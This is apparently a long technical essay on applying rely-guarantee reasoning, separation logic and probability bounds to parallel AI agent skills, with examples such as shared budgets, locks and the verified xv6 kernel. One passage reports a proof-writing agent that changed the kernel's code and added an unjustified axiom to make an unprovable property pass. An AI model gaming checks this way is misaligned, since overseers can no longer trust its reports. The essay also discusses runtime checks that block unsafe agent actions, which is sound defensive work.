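| Guarantee condition | if it changes t, it lowers it to an index whose entry passes |
| Postcondition | t is no higher than any passing index in its own group |

The postcondition is stable because it still holds if t is lowered further. When all the tasks have finished, t is no higher than any passing index in the array. By the dynamic invariant, t is either a passing index or one past the end, so t is the answer. The tasks violate Bernstein's conditions because they all write t, but each one benefits from the others' writes because it can skip any index above t.

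In an actual program, a task that finds a passing index must compare it with t and then write it. If another task lowers t below that index in between, the write raises t again and breaks the guarantee condition. This is the same gap between checking and acting that empties the budget. Jones closes the gap by giving t to a separate process that accepts a new value only if it is lower than the current one.

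A library of 50 skills needs 50 × 49 = 2,450 comparisons of a guarantee condition with a rely condition, while the Owicki-Gries method needs 269,500 checks. The library needs no pairwise comparisons if all its skills use one relation r as both their rely condition and their guarantee condition. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) includes an algebraic law for this case: imposing r in both roles on a parallel combination is equivalent to imposing it in both roles on each part. The author of a 51st skill then has to check that skill only against r. Choosing r is the hard part, because it has to be loose enough for every skill to obey and tight enough for every skill to depend on.

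### Rejecting and repairing the purchasing skills

A's outline contains the assertion b ≥ 60 between the check and the spend. A natural rely condition that makes it stable is that others never lower the balance:

R_A: b′ ≥ b

B exists to spend money, so the most it can promise about the direction of change is

G_B: b′ ≤ b

The parallel rule requires B's guarantee, G_B, to imply A's rely condition, R_A. The implication fails because a change from 100 to 40 satisfies G_B but violates R_A, so the rule rejects the pair before either skill runs.

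No choice of rely condition makes this version of A compatible with B. Even the loosest relation under which b ≥ 60 is stable allows others to make any change except taking the balance from 60 or more to below 60, and B's spend takes it from 100 to 40.

The check can reject skills that always succeed together. With 500 in the budget, both purchases always go through, but G_B still doesn't imply R_A, because neither condition limits how much B may spend in total. More detailed conditions could allow this case. If the budget starts with at least 120 and B promises to spend 60 at most once, the conditions guarantee that at least 60 remains when A is ready to spend. Better conditions take effort to write, and a designer may not find ones that work.

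For a budget of 100 the program has to change. Owicki and Gries have a statement for making several actions atomic, and with it each skill can check and spend in a single step:

if b ≥ 60, set b to b − 60 and take the item; otherwise decline.

The assertion b ≥ 60 now matters only inside the step, where no other skill can act, so it no longer has to be stable. Both skills can use the same relation as rely condition and guarantee condition:

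r: if b ≥ 0, then b′ ≥ 0

Each skill satisfies r, because it subtracts 60 only when at least 60 is there. The assertion b ≥ 0 is stable under r, and r implies r, so the parallel rule accepts the pair. A's new specification is

{b ≥ 0, r} A {r, b ≥ 0 and A has either bought its item or declined}

Strictly, A's rely condition must also say that others leave A's item and A's record of declining alone, which B does.

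The postcondition is weaker than that of A's purchase triple, under which A obtained the item whenever b ≥ 60 at the start, because r allows B to take the balance from 100 to 40 before A acts. A's caller now has to handle a refusal, even if the balance looked sufficient a moment earlier.

The two new postconditions together are weaker still than one would like. They allow an outcome in which both skills decline and the 100 is untouched, which can't actually happen. To rule it out, let n_A be 1 if A has its item and 0 if not, define n_B in the same way, and strengthen the conditions:

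- Both skills preserve the invariant b = 100 − 60 × (n_A + n_B) and b ≥ 0.
- Neither skill ever raises b or changes the other's n.
- A's postcondition becomes "n_A = 1 or b < 60", and B's becomes "n_B = 1 or b < 60".

The new postconditions are stable, because others can't change n_A or raise b back to 60. If neither skill had bought anything by the end, the invariant would give b = 100, contradicting both postconditions, which would then require b < 60. If both had bought, b would be −20, which violates the invariant. So exactly one skill buys its item and 40 remains.

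The stronger result requires a stricter rely condition that forbids other skills to raise the balance, so a third skill that tops up the budget would violate it. If top-ups were allowed, A could decline at a balance of 40 and finish when the balance is 140, making its postcondition false.

### Promises about the order of steps

A relation between two states can't express everything one skill may need from another. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) examines a case where the missing information is the order of the other program's steps.

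The case is a garbage collector by Ben-Ari. A running program stores its data in nodes of memory that point to one another, and a node that the program can no longer reach is garbage. The program is one process, the Mutator, which keeps changing pointers. A second process, the Collector, looks for garbage while the Mutator runs. It goes through all the nodes, and when it reaches a marked node, it marks the nodes that node points to. After each pass, it counts the marked nodes. If the count has risen, it makes another pass. Otherwise, it reclaims every unmarked node.

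Left unrestricted, the Mutator can trick the Collector into reclaiming memory that is still in use. Suppose only node B points to node C.

1. The Collector examines node A, which is marked and points to nothing.
2. The Mutator makes A point to C.
3. The Mutator removes the pointer from B to C.
4. The Collector examines B, finds no pointer there, and finishes the pass.

The Collector reclaims C although A points to it, because C is unmarked and the count hasn't risen. Ben-Ari's algorithm prevents this by requiring the Mutator, whenever it redirects a pointer, to mark the new target before making any other change. The count then rises, and the Collector makes another pass.

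An agent that cleans up code could make the same mistake. Suppose it scans file A for calls to a helper function and finds none. Another agent then moves the only call from file B to file A. The first agent scans B, again finds nothing, and deletes the helper as unused.

The Collector's rely condition should specify that the Mutator's steps come in the order redirect, mark, delete. A relation can't express this because it compares only the states before and after a series of steps, and "redirect, mark, delete" begins and ends in the same states as "redirect, delete, mark". Yatapanage also points out that the steps may not run together. The Collector may interrupt the Mutator after it redirects a pointer. Judging the Mutator's next step then requires knowing that it still has to mark, which the program's state doesn't record.

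One remedy is to add such a record for the sake of the proof. Owicki and Gries did this with what they called auxiliary variables, now usually called *ghost variables*. Even simple programs can need them. Suppose two processes each atomically add 1 to a variable y that starts at 0. Assertions about y alone can't prove that y ends at 2. Each process's precondition must hold when y = 0, so each postcondition must hold when y = 1, and the two postconditions together can't exclude y = 1. If the proof also uses two variables that record which process has acted, it is easy to show that y ends at 2. Ghost variables appear only in assignments to ghost variables, so deleting those assignments leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

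Yatapanage discusses an earlier proof of Ben-Ari's algorithm that uses a ghost variable *tbm* ("to be marked") to hold the node due to be marked. The Collector's rely condition can then require the Mutator to mark that node before doing anything else. But the Collector's specification now describes the inner workings of the Mutator, so anyone who redesigns the Mutator has to rewrite the Collector's specification too, which rely-guarantee reasoning was supposed to avoid. Temporal logic, which describes whole sequences of states, could express this order directly, but the prover would then have to reason about entire runs instead of single steps.

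Yatapanage proposes asking why the Collector needs the marking at all. At any moment the Collector has a set of nodes, called *safe*, that it has dealt with and won't necessarily revisit. It must not lose any node in use behind that set. The set is private to the Collector, so the Mutator's guarantee condition can't mention it. Yatapanage's *Holds For All* rule avoids this problem by having the Mutator's author prove a property of every set.

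Let σ and σ′ be the states before and after the Mutator acts. The rule needs a property p and a relation q such that

- p holds of *safe* in σ;
- for every set w, if p holds of w in σ and the Mutator keeps its guarantee condition, then q holds of w between σ and σ′;
- p and q, applied to *safe*, imply the Collector's rely condition.

The rely condition then follows in one line, since whatever is true of every set is true of *safe*. In the garbage collector, p holds when no marked node in the set points to an unmarked one. The relation q holds when either the number of marked nodes has risen or the Collector can still reach, by another route, every unmarked node it might have missed. The node due for marking is tracked in the Mutator's own specification but no longer appears in the Collector's rely condition.

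Several published proofs of this algorithm, including Ben-Ari's own, contained errors. Yatapanage has proved the main lemma by hand and is now checking the proofs by computer.

Yatapanage also describes which programs suit rely-guarantee reasoning. The classic successes, such as the array search, split a job into parts that interfere only when they record their results. The method has had more trouble with programs that let several processes work on one data structure without waiting, such as some queues and stacks. Amadio (2025) likewise mentions problems caused by the limited expressive power of such specifications in the lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics*. By this measure, agents that search separate sources and pool what they find should be easy to specify, but agents that reorganise a codebase while others are reading it will be difficult. Some logics limit the difficulty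 by using rely-guarantee conditions only for the shared part of memory and separation logic for the rest. One of these is RGSep, which Arlt and Vafeiadis (2026) extend to weaker models of memory in *RGSep under Release/Acquire Consistency*.

### Parallel tool calls

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes rely-guarantee conditions for language-model agents that call several tools at once. The conditions extend a scheme for sequential calls, in which each tool has a precondition and a postcondition written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model only suggests a call. A small program checks the precondition, runs the tool, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate. A *trajectory certificate* links the certificates of a whole run.

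The parts of the scheme have reached different stages.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Theorem that every step in a sequential trajectory met its conditions | Lean has checked the proof, which uses no axioms |
| Rely-guarantee conditions for parallel tool calls | specified only |
| Conditions on what an agent believes when it can't see the whole state | specified only |
| Rules about order, such as "authenticate before transfer" | specified only |

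Koomullil uses "specified" to mean that the obligation has been written down but not yet turned into checked Lean code. The rely-guarantee part is a one-sentence sketch in which each parallel branch declares which changes it tolerates and what it promises the others, and the runtime checks that these declarations are compatible.

The checked theorem doesn't carry over to parallel calls by itself. A trajectory certificate requires the state before each call to equal the state after the previous one, which assumes that nobody else is acting. If another agent edits a file between two calls, these states differ and the run has no valid certificate. If the runtime instead carries its own copy of the state forward without rechecking the files, it can still issue a certificate, but the certificate won't match the files.

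Koomullil tested the sequential scheme by inserting 18 unsafe proposals into the runs of an agent that managed files in a sandbox. The scheme's checks blocked 12, a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5, and without any checks all 18 went through. None of the three setups blocked any of six harmless actions, such as deletions. Five of the six unsafe proposals that passed the checks were deletions within the permitted number, so they broke no declared condition. The sixth moved a recently modified file, and the precondition for moving files didn't cover file age.

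Each run had its own sandbox, so the test involved no interference. One of its conditions was a limit of five deletions, which parallel calls could exceed. If two branches shared that limit, and each read a count of four before either deleted another file, the total would reach six. The runtime would have to check the count and delete the file in one atomic step, as in the repaired purchasing skills.

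Koomullil's rely-guarantee sketch is also ambiguous where it asks that the *conjunction* of the other branches' guarantees satisfy each branch's rely condition. If this means that each guarantee must separately imply the rely condition, it agrees with Jones. As a logical formula, it is too weak. Suppose A relies on b′ ≥ b, B is a spender that guarantees b′ ≤ b, and C tops up the budget and guarantees b′ ≥ b. The conjunction of B's and C's guarantees is b′ = b, which implies A's rely condition, so the test would accept all three skills even though B could spend the money between A's check and A's spend. Any single change comes from one branch and need only satisfy that branch's guarantee, so the right test uses "or" and requires any change that satisfies B's guarantee or C's to satisfy A's rely condition.

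The mathematics for the missing part is well established. Isabelle, another proof checker, has included a rely-guarantee library since 2003. *RG Locks* extends that library and applies it to three kinds of lock. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) uses Isabelle to prove a set of rely-guarantee rules sound. These proofs concern programs whose steps are all written down, and nobody can prove in advance that each step a language model chooses will satisfy a guarantee condition.

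Koomullil's design suggests a way around this, because the model has no direct access to the tools. The runtime could check the state before and after each proposed change against the branch's guarantee condition and refuse any change that violates it. The guarantee condition would then hold whatever the model proposed. Rely conditions are harder to enforce this way, because people and other programs can often change the same files without going through the runtime. The runtime can at best detect afterwards that such a change has broken a branch's rely condition.

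## Separation logic: giving each skill its own objects and its share of a budget

A rely condition lists the changes that others may make to the state a skill uses. If a skill works only on files that nobody else can touch, the list is empty. Separation logic starts from that case. It extends Hoare's logic so that an assertion about an object also gives its holder the exclusive right to use the object. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and several colleagues developed it around 2000 for sequential programs that access memory by address. O'Hearn later extended it to parallel programs.

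### The separating conjunction

The basic assertion x ↦ 1, read "x points to 1", describes a piece of memory consisting of a single cell, at address x, that contains 1. The *separating conjunction* P * Q, read "P and separately Q", holds if the memory can be divided into two parts that share no cell, with P true of one part and Q true of the other.

The separating conjunction * differs from an ordinary "and" when two names refer to the same thing, which programmers call aliasing. Suppose x and y both hold the address 10, and cell 10 contains 1. Then "x ↦ 1 and y ↦ 1" is true, but x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1 is false, because * requires two separate parts of memory and cell 10 can't be in both. A proof of x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 1 also proves that x and y are different cells. For the same reason, x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is false in every state.

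Ordinary facts can be repeated freely because P implies "P and P". Reynolds (2002), in *A Logic for Shared Mutable Data Structures*, points out that P does not imply P * P, and P * Q does not imply P. The holder of such an assertion can pass it on, like a banknote, but can't copy it or simply discard it.

Reynolds's opening example is a program that reverses a linked list in place. The program goes wrong if the part it has already reversed shares a cell with the rest. A proof in ordinary logic needs an extra clause to rule this out, and more clauses for every other list the program must leave alone. With the separating conjunction, each extra list adds one term to the assertion, so ten lists need ten terms instead of conditions separating 45 pairs.

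### The frame rule

Unlike in Hoare's logic, a triple {P} C {Q} also guarantees that C uses no memory outside the part P describes, except memory that C allocates itself. In Reynolds's definition, a program aborts if it reads, writes or frees a cell outside the memory it has, and the triple is false if even one run aborts. The precondition therefore serves as a footprint, and proving the triple checks that footprint.

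This makes the *frame rule* possible. From

{P} C {Q}

one may conclude

{P * F} C {Q * F}

where F, the frame, is any assertion that doesn't mention a program variable that C changes. The rule is valid because extra memory makes no difference to C. If C can run in a small memory without aborting, then in a larger one it makes the same changes to the small part and leaves the rest alone.

The star is essential here. Let [x] := 2 be the command that stores 2 in the cell at x. If the rule worked with an ordinary "and", {x ↦ 1} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2} would give

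{x ↦ 1 and y ↦ 1} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 and y ↦ 1}

which is false when x and y are the same cell.

The same notation works for files. Suppose skill T translates a report and skill S changes a timeout in a settings file:

- {report ↦ English} T {report ↦ French}
- {settings ↦ 30} S {settings ↦ 60}

Each triple mentions only the file that its skill touches. The frame rule, with settings ↦ 30 as the frame, turns the first into

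{report ↦ English * settings ↦ 30} T {report ↦ French * settings ↦ 30}

so T's author never had to consider the settings file. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, calls this the principle of local reasoning. Under Bernstein's conditions, a skill that promises to leave the rest of a folder unchanged has to include the whole folder in its read set. With the frame rule, the skill's specification can omit the rest of the folder, and whoever holds those files adds them as a frame.

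O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023), in *Uniqueness is Separation*, spell out what such a triple implies about objects. Let p be the set of objects that a program receives and p′ the set it returns. Then a single triple, with the objects in p in its precondition and those in p′ in its postcondition, implies three things:

- Leak freedom: an object in p but not in p′ no longer exists afterwards.
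- Fresh allocation: an object in p′ but not in p did not exist before.
- Inertia: an object in neither set is unchanged.

With leak freedom, the audiobook skill's specification would have shown that it deletes its source recordings. Its triple would list the segments in the precondition and only the finished book in the postcondition. A version that kept the segments would have to list them in both. A developer who planned to transcribe the segments afterwards could tell the two versions apart from their triples, without reading the code.

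### Running skills on separate objects

The rule for disjoint parallel skills is short. From

{P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}

one may conclude

{P₁ * P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂}

provided that neither program changes a variable that the other's assertions mention. For the two file skills, the rule gives

{report ↦ English * settings ↦ 30} T ∥ S {report ↦ French * settings ↦ 60}

Separation logic has no interference check, because each proof already guarantees that its skill stays within its own part of the state. A library of 50 skills therefore needs no pairwise comparisons in advance. Whoever starts several skills together has to show that the current state divides into the parts they need.

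A skill may refer to an object without owning it. In one of O'Hearn's examples, two parallel commands link two cells, x and y, into a loop. One stores y's address in x, and the other stores x's address in y. Each command uses the address of the other's cell but never reads or writes that cell, so the rule applies.

The division can also depend on the data. O'Hearn describes a program that deletes a binary tree by deleting the left and right subtrees in parallel and then freeing the root. The assertion "root points to a tree" unfolds into the root node, the left subtree and the right subtree, joined by stars, and each parallel call takes one subtree. Parallel quicksort works similarly on parts of one array. Comparing declared footprints would rule out running these calls in parallel, because "the tree" or "the array" would be in both write sets.

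It was difficult to prove that the full logic, including its treatment of locks, never certifies a faulty program. Stephen Brookes eventually did so, and he and O'Hearn received the 2016 Gödel Prize for their papers on concurrent separation logic.

If a precondition requires the same object twice, no state satisfies it, so the triple is true of any program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, warn that it is easy to write such a precondition by accident. They guard against it by deriving, from all their triples, one theorem that describes the running machine and doesn't depend on the logic. An unsatisfiable precondition would block that derivation.

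### Passing ownership through a lock

Skills that must use the same object can take turns owning it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain this with a lock that protects a counter. The lock is a memory cell l that contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when somebody has it. Let P be the assertion that describes the protected state, here "count ↦ v for some v". The lock's invariant, which holds at every moment, is

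(l ↦ 0 * P) or l ↦ 1

Ownership then moves as follows:

1. A skill that wants the lock writes 1 into l and reads the old value, in one atomic step.
2. If the old value was 1, another skill has the lock, and the first skill gets nothing and tries again.
3. If the old value was 0, the invariant contained P. Since l is now 1, the invariant holds without P, so the skill takes P away with it.
4. The skill works on the counter as if it were alone. Adding 1 may take three separate instructions, and nobody can change the counter between them.
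5. To release the lock, the skill writes 0 into l. The invariant then needs P again, so the skill has to give it back.

For the shared budget of 100, let P be "b ↦ v for some v ≥ 0". Skill A takes the lock and finds b ↦ 100. It checks that 100 is at least 60, spends 60, and now holds b ↦ 40. Since 40 ≥ 0, A can return P and release the lock. B then takes the lock, finds 40, and declines to spend.

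Suppose A releases the lock after the check and takes it again before the spend. A gives up b ↦ 100 at the release and gets back only "b ↦ v for some v ≥ 0". The proof then fails at the spend because it can no longer show that b ≥ 60. If A never takes the lock, the proof fails even earlier, because A may not read b without P.

A triple still doesn't rule out deadlock. Kaashoek and Zeldovich give every lock a rank and let a skill take a lock only if it ranks above all those the skill already holds, so skills can't end up waiting for one another in a circle. Locks also cause delays, because an agent that holds one while it calls a language model between checking the budget and spending from it would keep every other purchaser waiting for the whole call.

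### Sharing an object among readers

Under exclusive ownership, two skills could not read the same price list at once, although Bernstein's conditions allow it. *Fractional permissions* fix this by attaching a number between 0 and 1 to ownership. A skill needs the full permission, 1, to write, but any smaller share is enough to read. Shares of one object add up, so the holder of 1 can give ½ to each of two readers and collect the halves later.

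While a skill holds any share of an object, no other skill can change it, because writing requires all the shares. In Section 2's example from *S-Bus*, four agents read one database description and one of them switches it to another database. Under this scheme, each agent would hold a quarter of the description. The agent making the switch would need the other three quarters, and would get them only when the others had finished reading.

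Fractions weaken the star, however. If x and y are the same cell, one skill can hold half of it as x and another can hold the other half as y, so "half of x and separately half of y" no longer shows that x and y are different. It also doesn't imply "half of the pair consisting of x and separately y", which needs two cells. Researchers responded with two conjunctions, a strong one that keeps its parts disjoint and a weak one that lets read shares overlap.

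When a program starts with two disjoint trees and lets parallel threads read them, its proof must switch from the strong conjunction to the weak one, and afterwards it can't recover the fact that the trees were disjoint. *Compositional Verification in Concurrent Separation Logic with Permissions Regions* (Le, 2025) attaches a label to each region of memory and records separately which labels are disjoint, so that the proof can restore the strong conjunction when the threads finish.

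Le's tool, CoSL, also computes frames automatically. Suppose a caller holds half of x and half of y, and calls a procedure that needs a quarter of x. CoSL keeps the remaining quarter of x and half of y as the frame, and adds the returned quarter back afterwards. Le tested the prototype on ten small concurrent programs. One processes a tree with two parallel recursive calls that both read a second tree, and Le shows that the previous system of this kind could not verify it. The tests show that automation is possible, but the programs are much smaller than a library of skills.

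### Dividing a budget

A lock protects the budget limit, but B may still empty the budget before A's turn. A can avoid this if it owns part of the money. Let budget(n) be the right to spend n. It is a token in the proof, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich would call ghost state, and tokens split and join by addition:

budget(m + n) ⇔ budget(m) * budget(n)

An invariant requires the real balance to equal the sum of all tokens. Spending k lowers the balance by k and uses up budget(k) in the same atomic step. The balance never goes negative because no token is negative.

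Each skill now has a simple specification:

- {budget(60)} A {A has its item}
- {budget(60)} B {B has its item}

This guarantee is stronger than that of the repaired skills in the previous section, which could be refused. No other skill can spend A's 60, so the money is available to A once it starts.

By the parallel rule, running A and B in parallel needs budget(60) * budget(60), which is budget(120). A budget of 100 splits into 60 for A and 40 for B, which doesn't meet B's precondition. Adding the two preconditions is enough to detect the clash before either skill runs. With 120, both skills buy their items in every interleaving and the balance ends at 0. With 130, the remaining 10 is a frame that another skill can use.

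| Design | What a skill can rely on once it starts | Starting with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then spend | nothing | the balance may end at −20 |
| Check and spend under a lock | the limit holds, but others may spend first | one skill buys, the other declines |
| Each skill owns 60 | the limit holds and the money is there | only one skill can start |

The memory allocator in xv6, a small operating system kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified, uses both of the safe designs. During startup, one processor owns an exact count of the free pages of memory, and the proof guarantees that a request succeeds as long as the count is above zero. Once the other processors begin to allocate, no processor owns the count. All of them can request pages, and any request may fail.

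Tokens can also bound quantities that people don't usually think of as budgets, such as reference counts. The same kernel counts the references to each open file without checking whether the counter overflows. The proof gives each process a fixed number of reference slots when the machine starts, and every increase of a counter needs a slot. The total number of slots is too small for any counter to overflow.

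Fixed shares waste money when skills seldom spend their maximum. Suppose 20 skills each cost 10 in nine runs out of ten and 60 in the tenth. Reserving the maximum for all of them takes 1,200, and on average they spend 300. If their costs are independent, a shared pool of 500 would cover about 99.8% of runs, but then no individual skill is certain of its money. (A related technique, error credits, divides up the permitted probability of failure in the same way as money.)

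Returning unspent money recovers some of the waste. In Khan's experiment, each sub-agent reserved 31 of the cap of 60, so only one could start, and it used 23. If it returned its unused 8 when it finished, the pool would hold 37, enough for a second agent to run after it. If the second also used 23 and returned the rest, the pool would hold 14, too little for a third.

Handing out money in instalments also reduces waste, but it can cause deadlock. If two skills each take 50 from a budget of 100 and then each need 10 more, neither can finish. To guarantee that deadlock won't happen, a designer has to know the most each skill could need in advance.

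Finding a good maximum can be hard. The xv6 file system limits how many disk blocks each operation may write to its log, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed three versions of their accounting to prove that the kernel stays within this limit. The first version counted every write, and the proof failed because the kernel often writes the same block several times while the log stores it only once. The second tracked which blocks an operation had already logged, but it could not handle lookups of long file paths while other processes delete the directories along them. In that case the limit holds only because the deletions have already logged the same blocks.

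### RGSep: private objects and shared objects

Rely-guarantee reasoning works well for shared state that changes too often to put under a lock. But it requires a skill's author to describe everything others might do, and even to state the trivial condition that they leave the skill's own things alone. In the previous section, for example, A's rely condition strictly had to say that nobody else takes A's item.

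In 2007, Vafeiadis and Parkinson combined the two methods in a logic called RGSep, which divides the state into a private part for each skill and one shared part. Assertions about private state follow the rules of separation logic and need no stability check, because no other skill can touch the objects they describe. Assertions about shared state must be stable under the skill's rely condition, as in Jones's method.

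RGSep writes rely and guarantee conditions as sets of *actions*. An action P ⇝ Q replaces a piece of the shared state that satisfies P with a piece that satisfies Q and leaves the rest of the shared state unchanged. The purchase becomes

b ↦ v ⇝ b ↦ v − 60, provided that v ≥ 60

Each skill may perform this action, and each stays correct when the other performs it. It preserves b ≥ 0, the only assertion about shared state that A's proof still needs outside its atomic step. A's item is private, so it doesn't appear in the rely condition.

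An action can also move an object between the shared part and a private part. When a skill takes the lock on the counter, the action is

l ↦ 0 * count ↦ v ⇝ l ↦ 1

The counter has left the shared state, and the skill now owns it. The action for releasing the lock puts it back.

When two skills run in parallel, RGSep joins their assertions about private state with a star. It joins their assertions about shared state with an ordinary "and", because both describe the same objects. RGSep reduces to the rule for disjoint skills if nothing is shared, and to rely-guarantee reasoning if nothing is private. It inherits the weakness that Yatapanage found in the garbage collector proofs, because actions can't express the order of several steps.

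### The verified xv6 kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6, a Unix-like kernel that universities use for teaching, is the clearest evidence of what ownership reasoning can now handle. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and was not written with verification in mind. The proof covers the compiled machine code running on a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V processor. Interrupts may arrive at any instruction, the disk may write to memory while programs run, and the power may fail at any point.

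The main theorem specifies what the system can print on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages, no matter how the eight cores interleave. The theorem also covers several other commands, files that survive a reboot, and untrusted programs that the user runs in a restricted mode.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich built the proof with Claude Code, a tool that runs language-model agents, in 102 days, including the time to develop their version of the logic. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, of which the agents wrote roughly 1.27 million and tools generated the rest. The Rocq proof checker verified all of it. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words, and paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions. When the researchers changed the kernel's source code, the agents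 needed a median of 35 minutes to repair the proof, which matters as much as the proof's size for a library whose skills keep changing.

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, several of them caused by interference. One involved the serial port, which sends text to the console through a small queue. User programs and kernel messages took separate routes to this queue, and each route checked for space before writing. If both checked at the same moment, they could overfill it, just as the two purchasing skills can overdraw the budget. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had proved each route correct by itself. They found the error only when they combined the proofs, because both proofs assumed ownership of the queue. They fixed it with a single lock.

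In another case, a function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the process's own lock. But that record belonged to a different lock, so the proof could not justify the write.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that the agents proved functions well once they had clear specifications, but that designing invariants and dividing up ownership took manual effort. A bug in the kernel made one property false. An agent that could not prove the property changed the kernel's code, and on another attempt added an axiom that assumed the missing fact. The researchers caught both changes.

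The theorem covers only safety. It doesn't guarantee that the kernel ever responds or that processes can't leak information to one another (the security sense of noninterference).

### Where ownership fits agents badly

In xv6, any code that can change memory either follows the proof's rules or runs behind hardware protection that the proof covers. Agents often work in environments where other programs can change shared state without either safeguard.

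Aliases are one difficulty. Two paths can lead to the same file through a symbolic link, and two web addresses can open the same record, so a scheduler that assigns ownership by name may give one object to two agents. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) describe the same problem in ordinary programs, where leftover copies of an address make it hard to be sure that no other code can reach a module's internal data. The xv6 proof has to show that no two addresses in a user program's memory lead to the same physical byte. It can't rule out shared access to the console, because an untrusted program may keep a copy of its access. Once the user runs such a program, the theorem doesn't cover console output until the next reboot.

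Programming languages that enforce ownership usually include a way around it. O'Connor and colleagues note that Rust has "unsafe" blocks and that their own language, Cogent, can call C code, both because strict ownership makes some data structures impossible to express. The guarantee then depends on a separate proof about the exempt code. An agent's command line is the same kind of exemption, since one command can access any file the agent's account can access, whatever the agent's task description lists.

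Effects that spread beyond the named object are harder to notice. Saving a settings file may cause another program to restart a service. If the specification of "edit" mentions only the file, it is false, and every conclusion from the frame rule is unsafe. Even reading can change shared state. On the processor in the xv6 proof, reading from memory can cause the hardware to mark the page as used in a table that all eight cores share. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to include these writes in their invariants, and in doing so found an error in the official processor model that let one core restore a table entry another had deleted. The makers of an agent's tools rarely document such effects as completely as a processor manual does.

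Ownership also does little to protect conditions that span several skills' objects. In the bank example from *Seeing is Believing*, Alice and Bob withdraw from different accounts, but the rule applies to their combined balance. Giving each of them ownership of one account protects the accounts but not the rule. Dividing the $60 total into withdrawal rights protects the rule, because two $40 withdrawals would need $80 in rights. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did something similar for the file system, where the link count stored with each file has to match the number of directory entries that point to it. Each entry carries one unit of the file's count, and deleting the entry gives the unit back, so no step has to inspect the whole disk.

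Giving each skill a share works for quantities that add up, such as a budget. It is less clear what to divide when one agent renames a function in its own file while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. Both agents respect ownership, but the program no longer builds. Many developers give each coding agent a separate working copy, which postpones this clash until someone merges the changes.

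An agent may also stop without returning what it owns. In xv6, a parent process decides in advance what its child must return when it exits, but the kernel can kill the child at any instruction. The proof therefore requires that the verified programs never cause such a kill, and if one happens anyway, its claims about the console no longer hold. If an agent crashes or runs out of tokens while holding a share of the budget, no other agent can use that share until something reclaims it. A time limit on ownership would help, as long as the agent can't resume later and spend the expired share.

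Physical objects have no such protection. A robot's planner can assign a cup to one arm, and the other arm's controller can respect that, but a person can still pick the cup up. The most a designer can do is write a rely condition about how people behave and have the robot look again before it reaches.

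## Combining guarantees that hold only with some probability

A learned skill usually comes with a success rate instead of a proof. Suppose one skill succeeds in 95% of its tests and another in 90%, and a designer wants to know how often both will succeed when they run together. The two rates alone don't justify any figure, including their product, 85.5%.

Skills may succeed together much less or much more often than we would predict from their individual success rates. Each purchasing skill always gets its item when it runs alone, but the two can never both succeed because the budget doesn't cover both items. Conversely, two robots that each always fail to lift a table alone may always succeed when they lift it together.

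A useful rate has to cover environments with other skills in them, and a rely condition can specify which ones.

### Counting only the first violation

Suppose that several skills have the four conditions of rely-guarantee reasoning. Each skill's precondition holds at the start, each skill's guarantee condition implies every other skill's rely condition, and any change from outside the group satisfies all the rely conditions. Give skill *i* two numbers:

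- e_i bounds the probability that the skill ends without its postcondition, in any environment that keeps its rely condition.
- g_i bounds the probability that the skill ever breaks its own guarantee condition, in any such environment.

Then

Pr(any skill fails or breaks its guarantee condition) ≤ Σᵢ (e_i + g_i)

This needs a proof because e_i and g_i assume that the environment satisfies the rely condition. Once one skill breaks its guarantee condition, that assumption may no longer hold for the others. The proof avoids this problem by considering only the first violation, as in the earlier argument that the parallel rule isn't circular.

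1. If anything goes wrong in a run, then either some skill *i* is the first to break its guarantee condition, or nobody breaks one and some skill *i* misses its postcondition.
2. For a given skill *i*, imagine an altered environment that acts exactly as the other skills do, but freezes just before any of them would break a guarantee condition. Doing nothing always satisfies a rely condition, so this environment keeps the rely condition of *i* throughout.
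3. If *i* commits the first violation in the real run, nothing has frozen yet, so *i* commits the same violation in the altered environment. The probability of this is at most g_i.
4. If nobody commits a violation, the two environments are identical, and *i* misses its postcondition with probability at most e_i.
5. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding the cases for all the skills gives the bound.

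With e = 0.05 and g = 0.02, each skill adds 0.07 to the bound on the probability that at least one skill fails. Two such skills both succeed with probability at least 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. For twenty skills the failure bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

| Skills | All succeed, by the bound | All succeed, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.86 | 0.86 |
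| 5 | at least 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 10 | at least 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 20 | no bound | 0.23 |

To promise that all twenty succeed nine times in ten, the designer needs e_i + g_i to be at most 0.005 for each.

Each of the twenty skills still has a useful bound on its own probability of failure. A skill fails only if it misses its postcondition when no skill has violated a guarantee, or if some skill commits a first violation, so the probability is at most 0.05 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.45, of which the g terms contribute 0.40. If a runtime refuses any change that would break a guarantee condition, no skill can make another fail by violating its guarantee. A refusal may make the refused skill fail, so e_i may rise to 0.07, but each skill then succeeds with probability at least 0.93.

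The bound does not cover skills that wait forever. A skill that must wait for another to act would never finish in an environment that does nothing, and every rely condition permits that environment. So e_i can count only runs that finish, as a Hoare triple does.

### Failures that are not independent

The proof does not assume that the skills fail independently. This makes the bound pessimistic, but the worst case is possible. Suppose twenty skills use the same random number, and each fails when the number falls in its own 7% of the range. If these parts together cover the whole range, at least one skill fails in every run.

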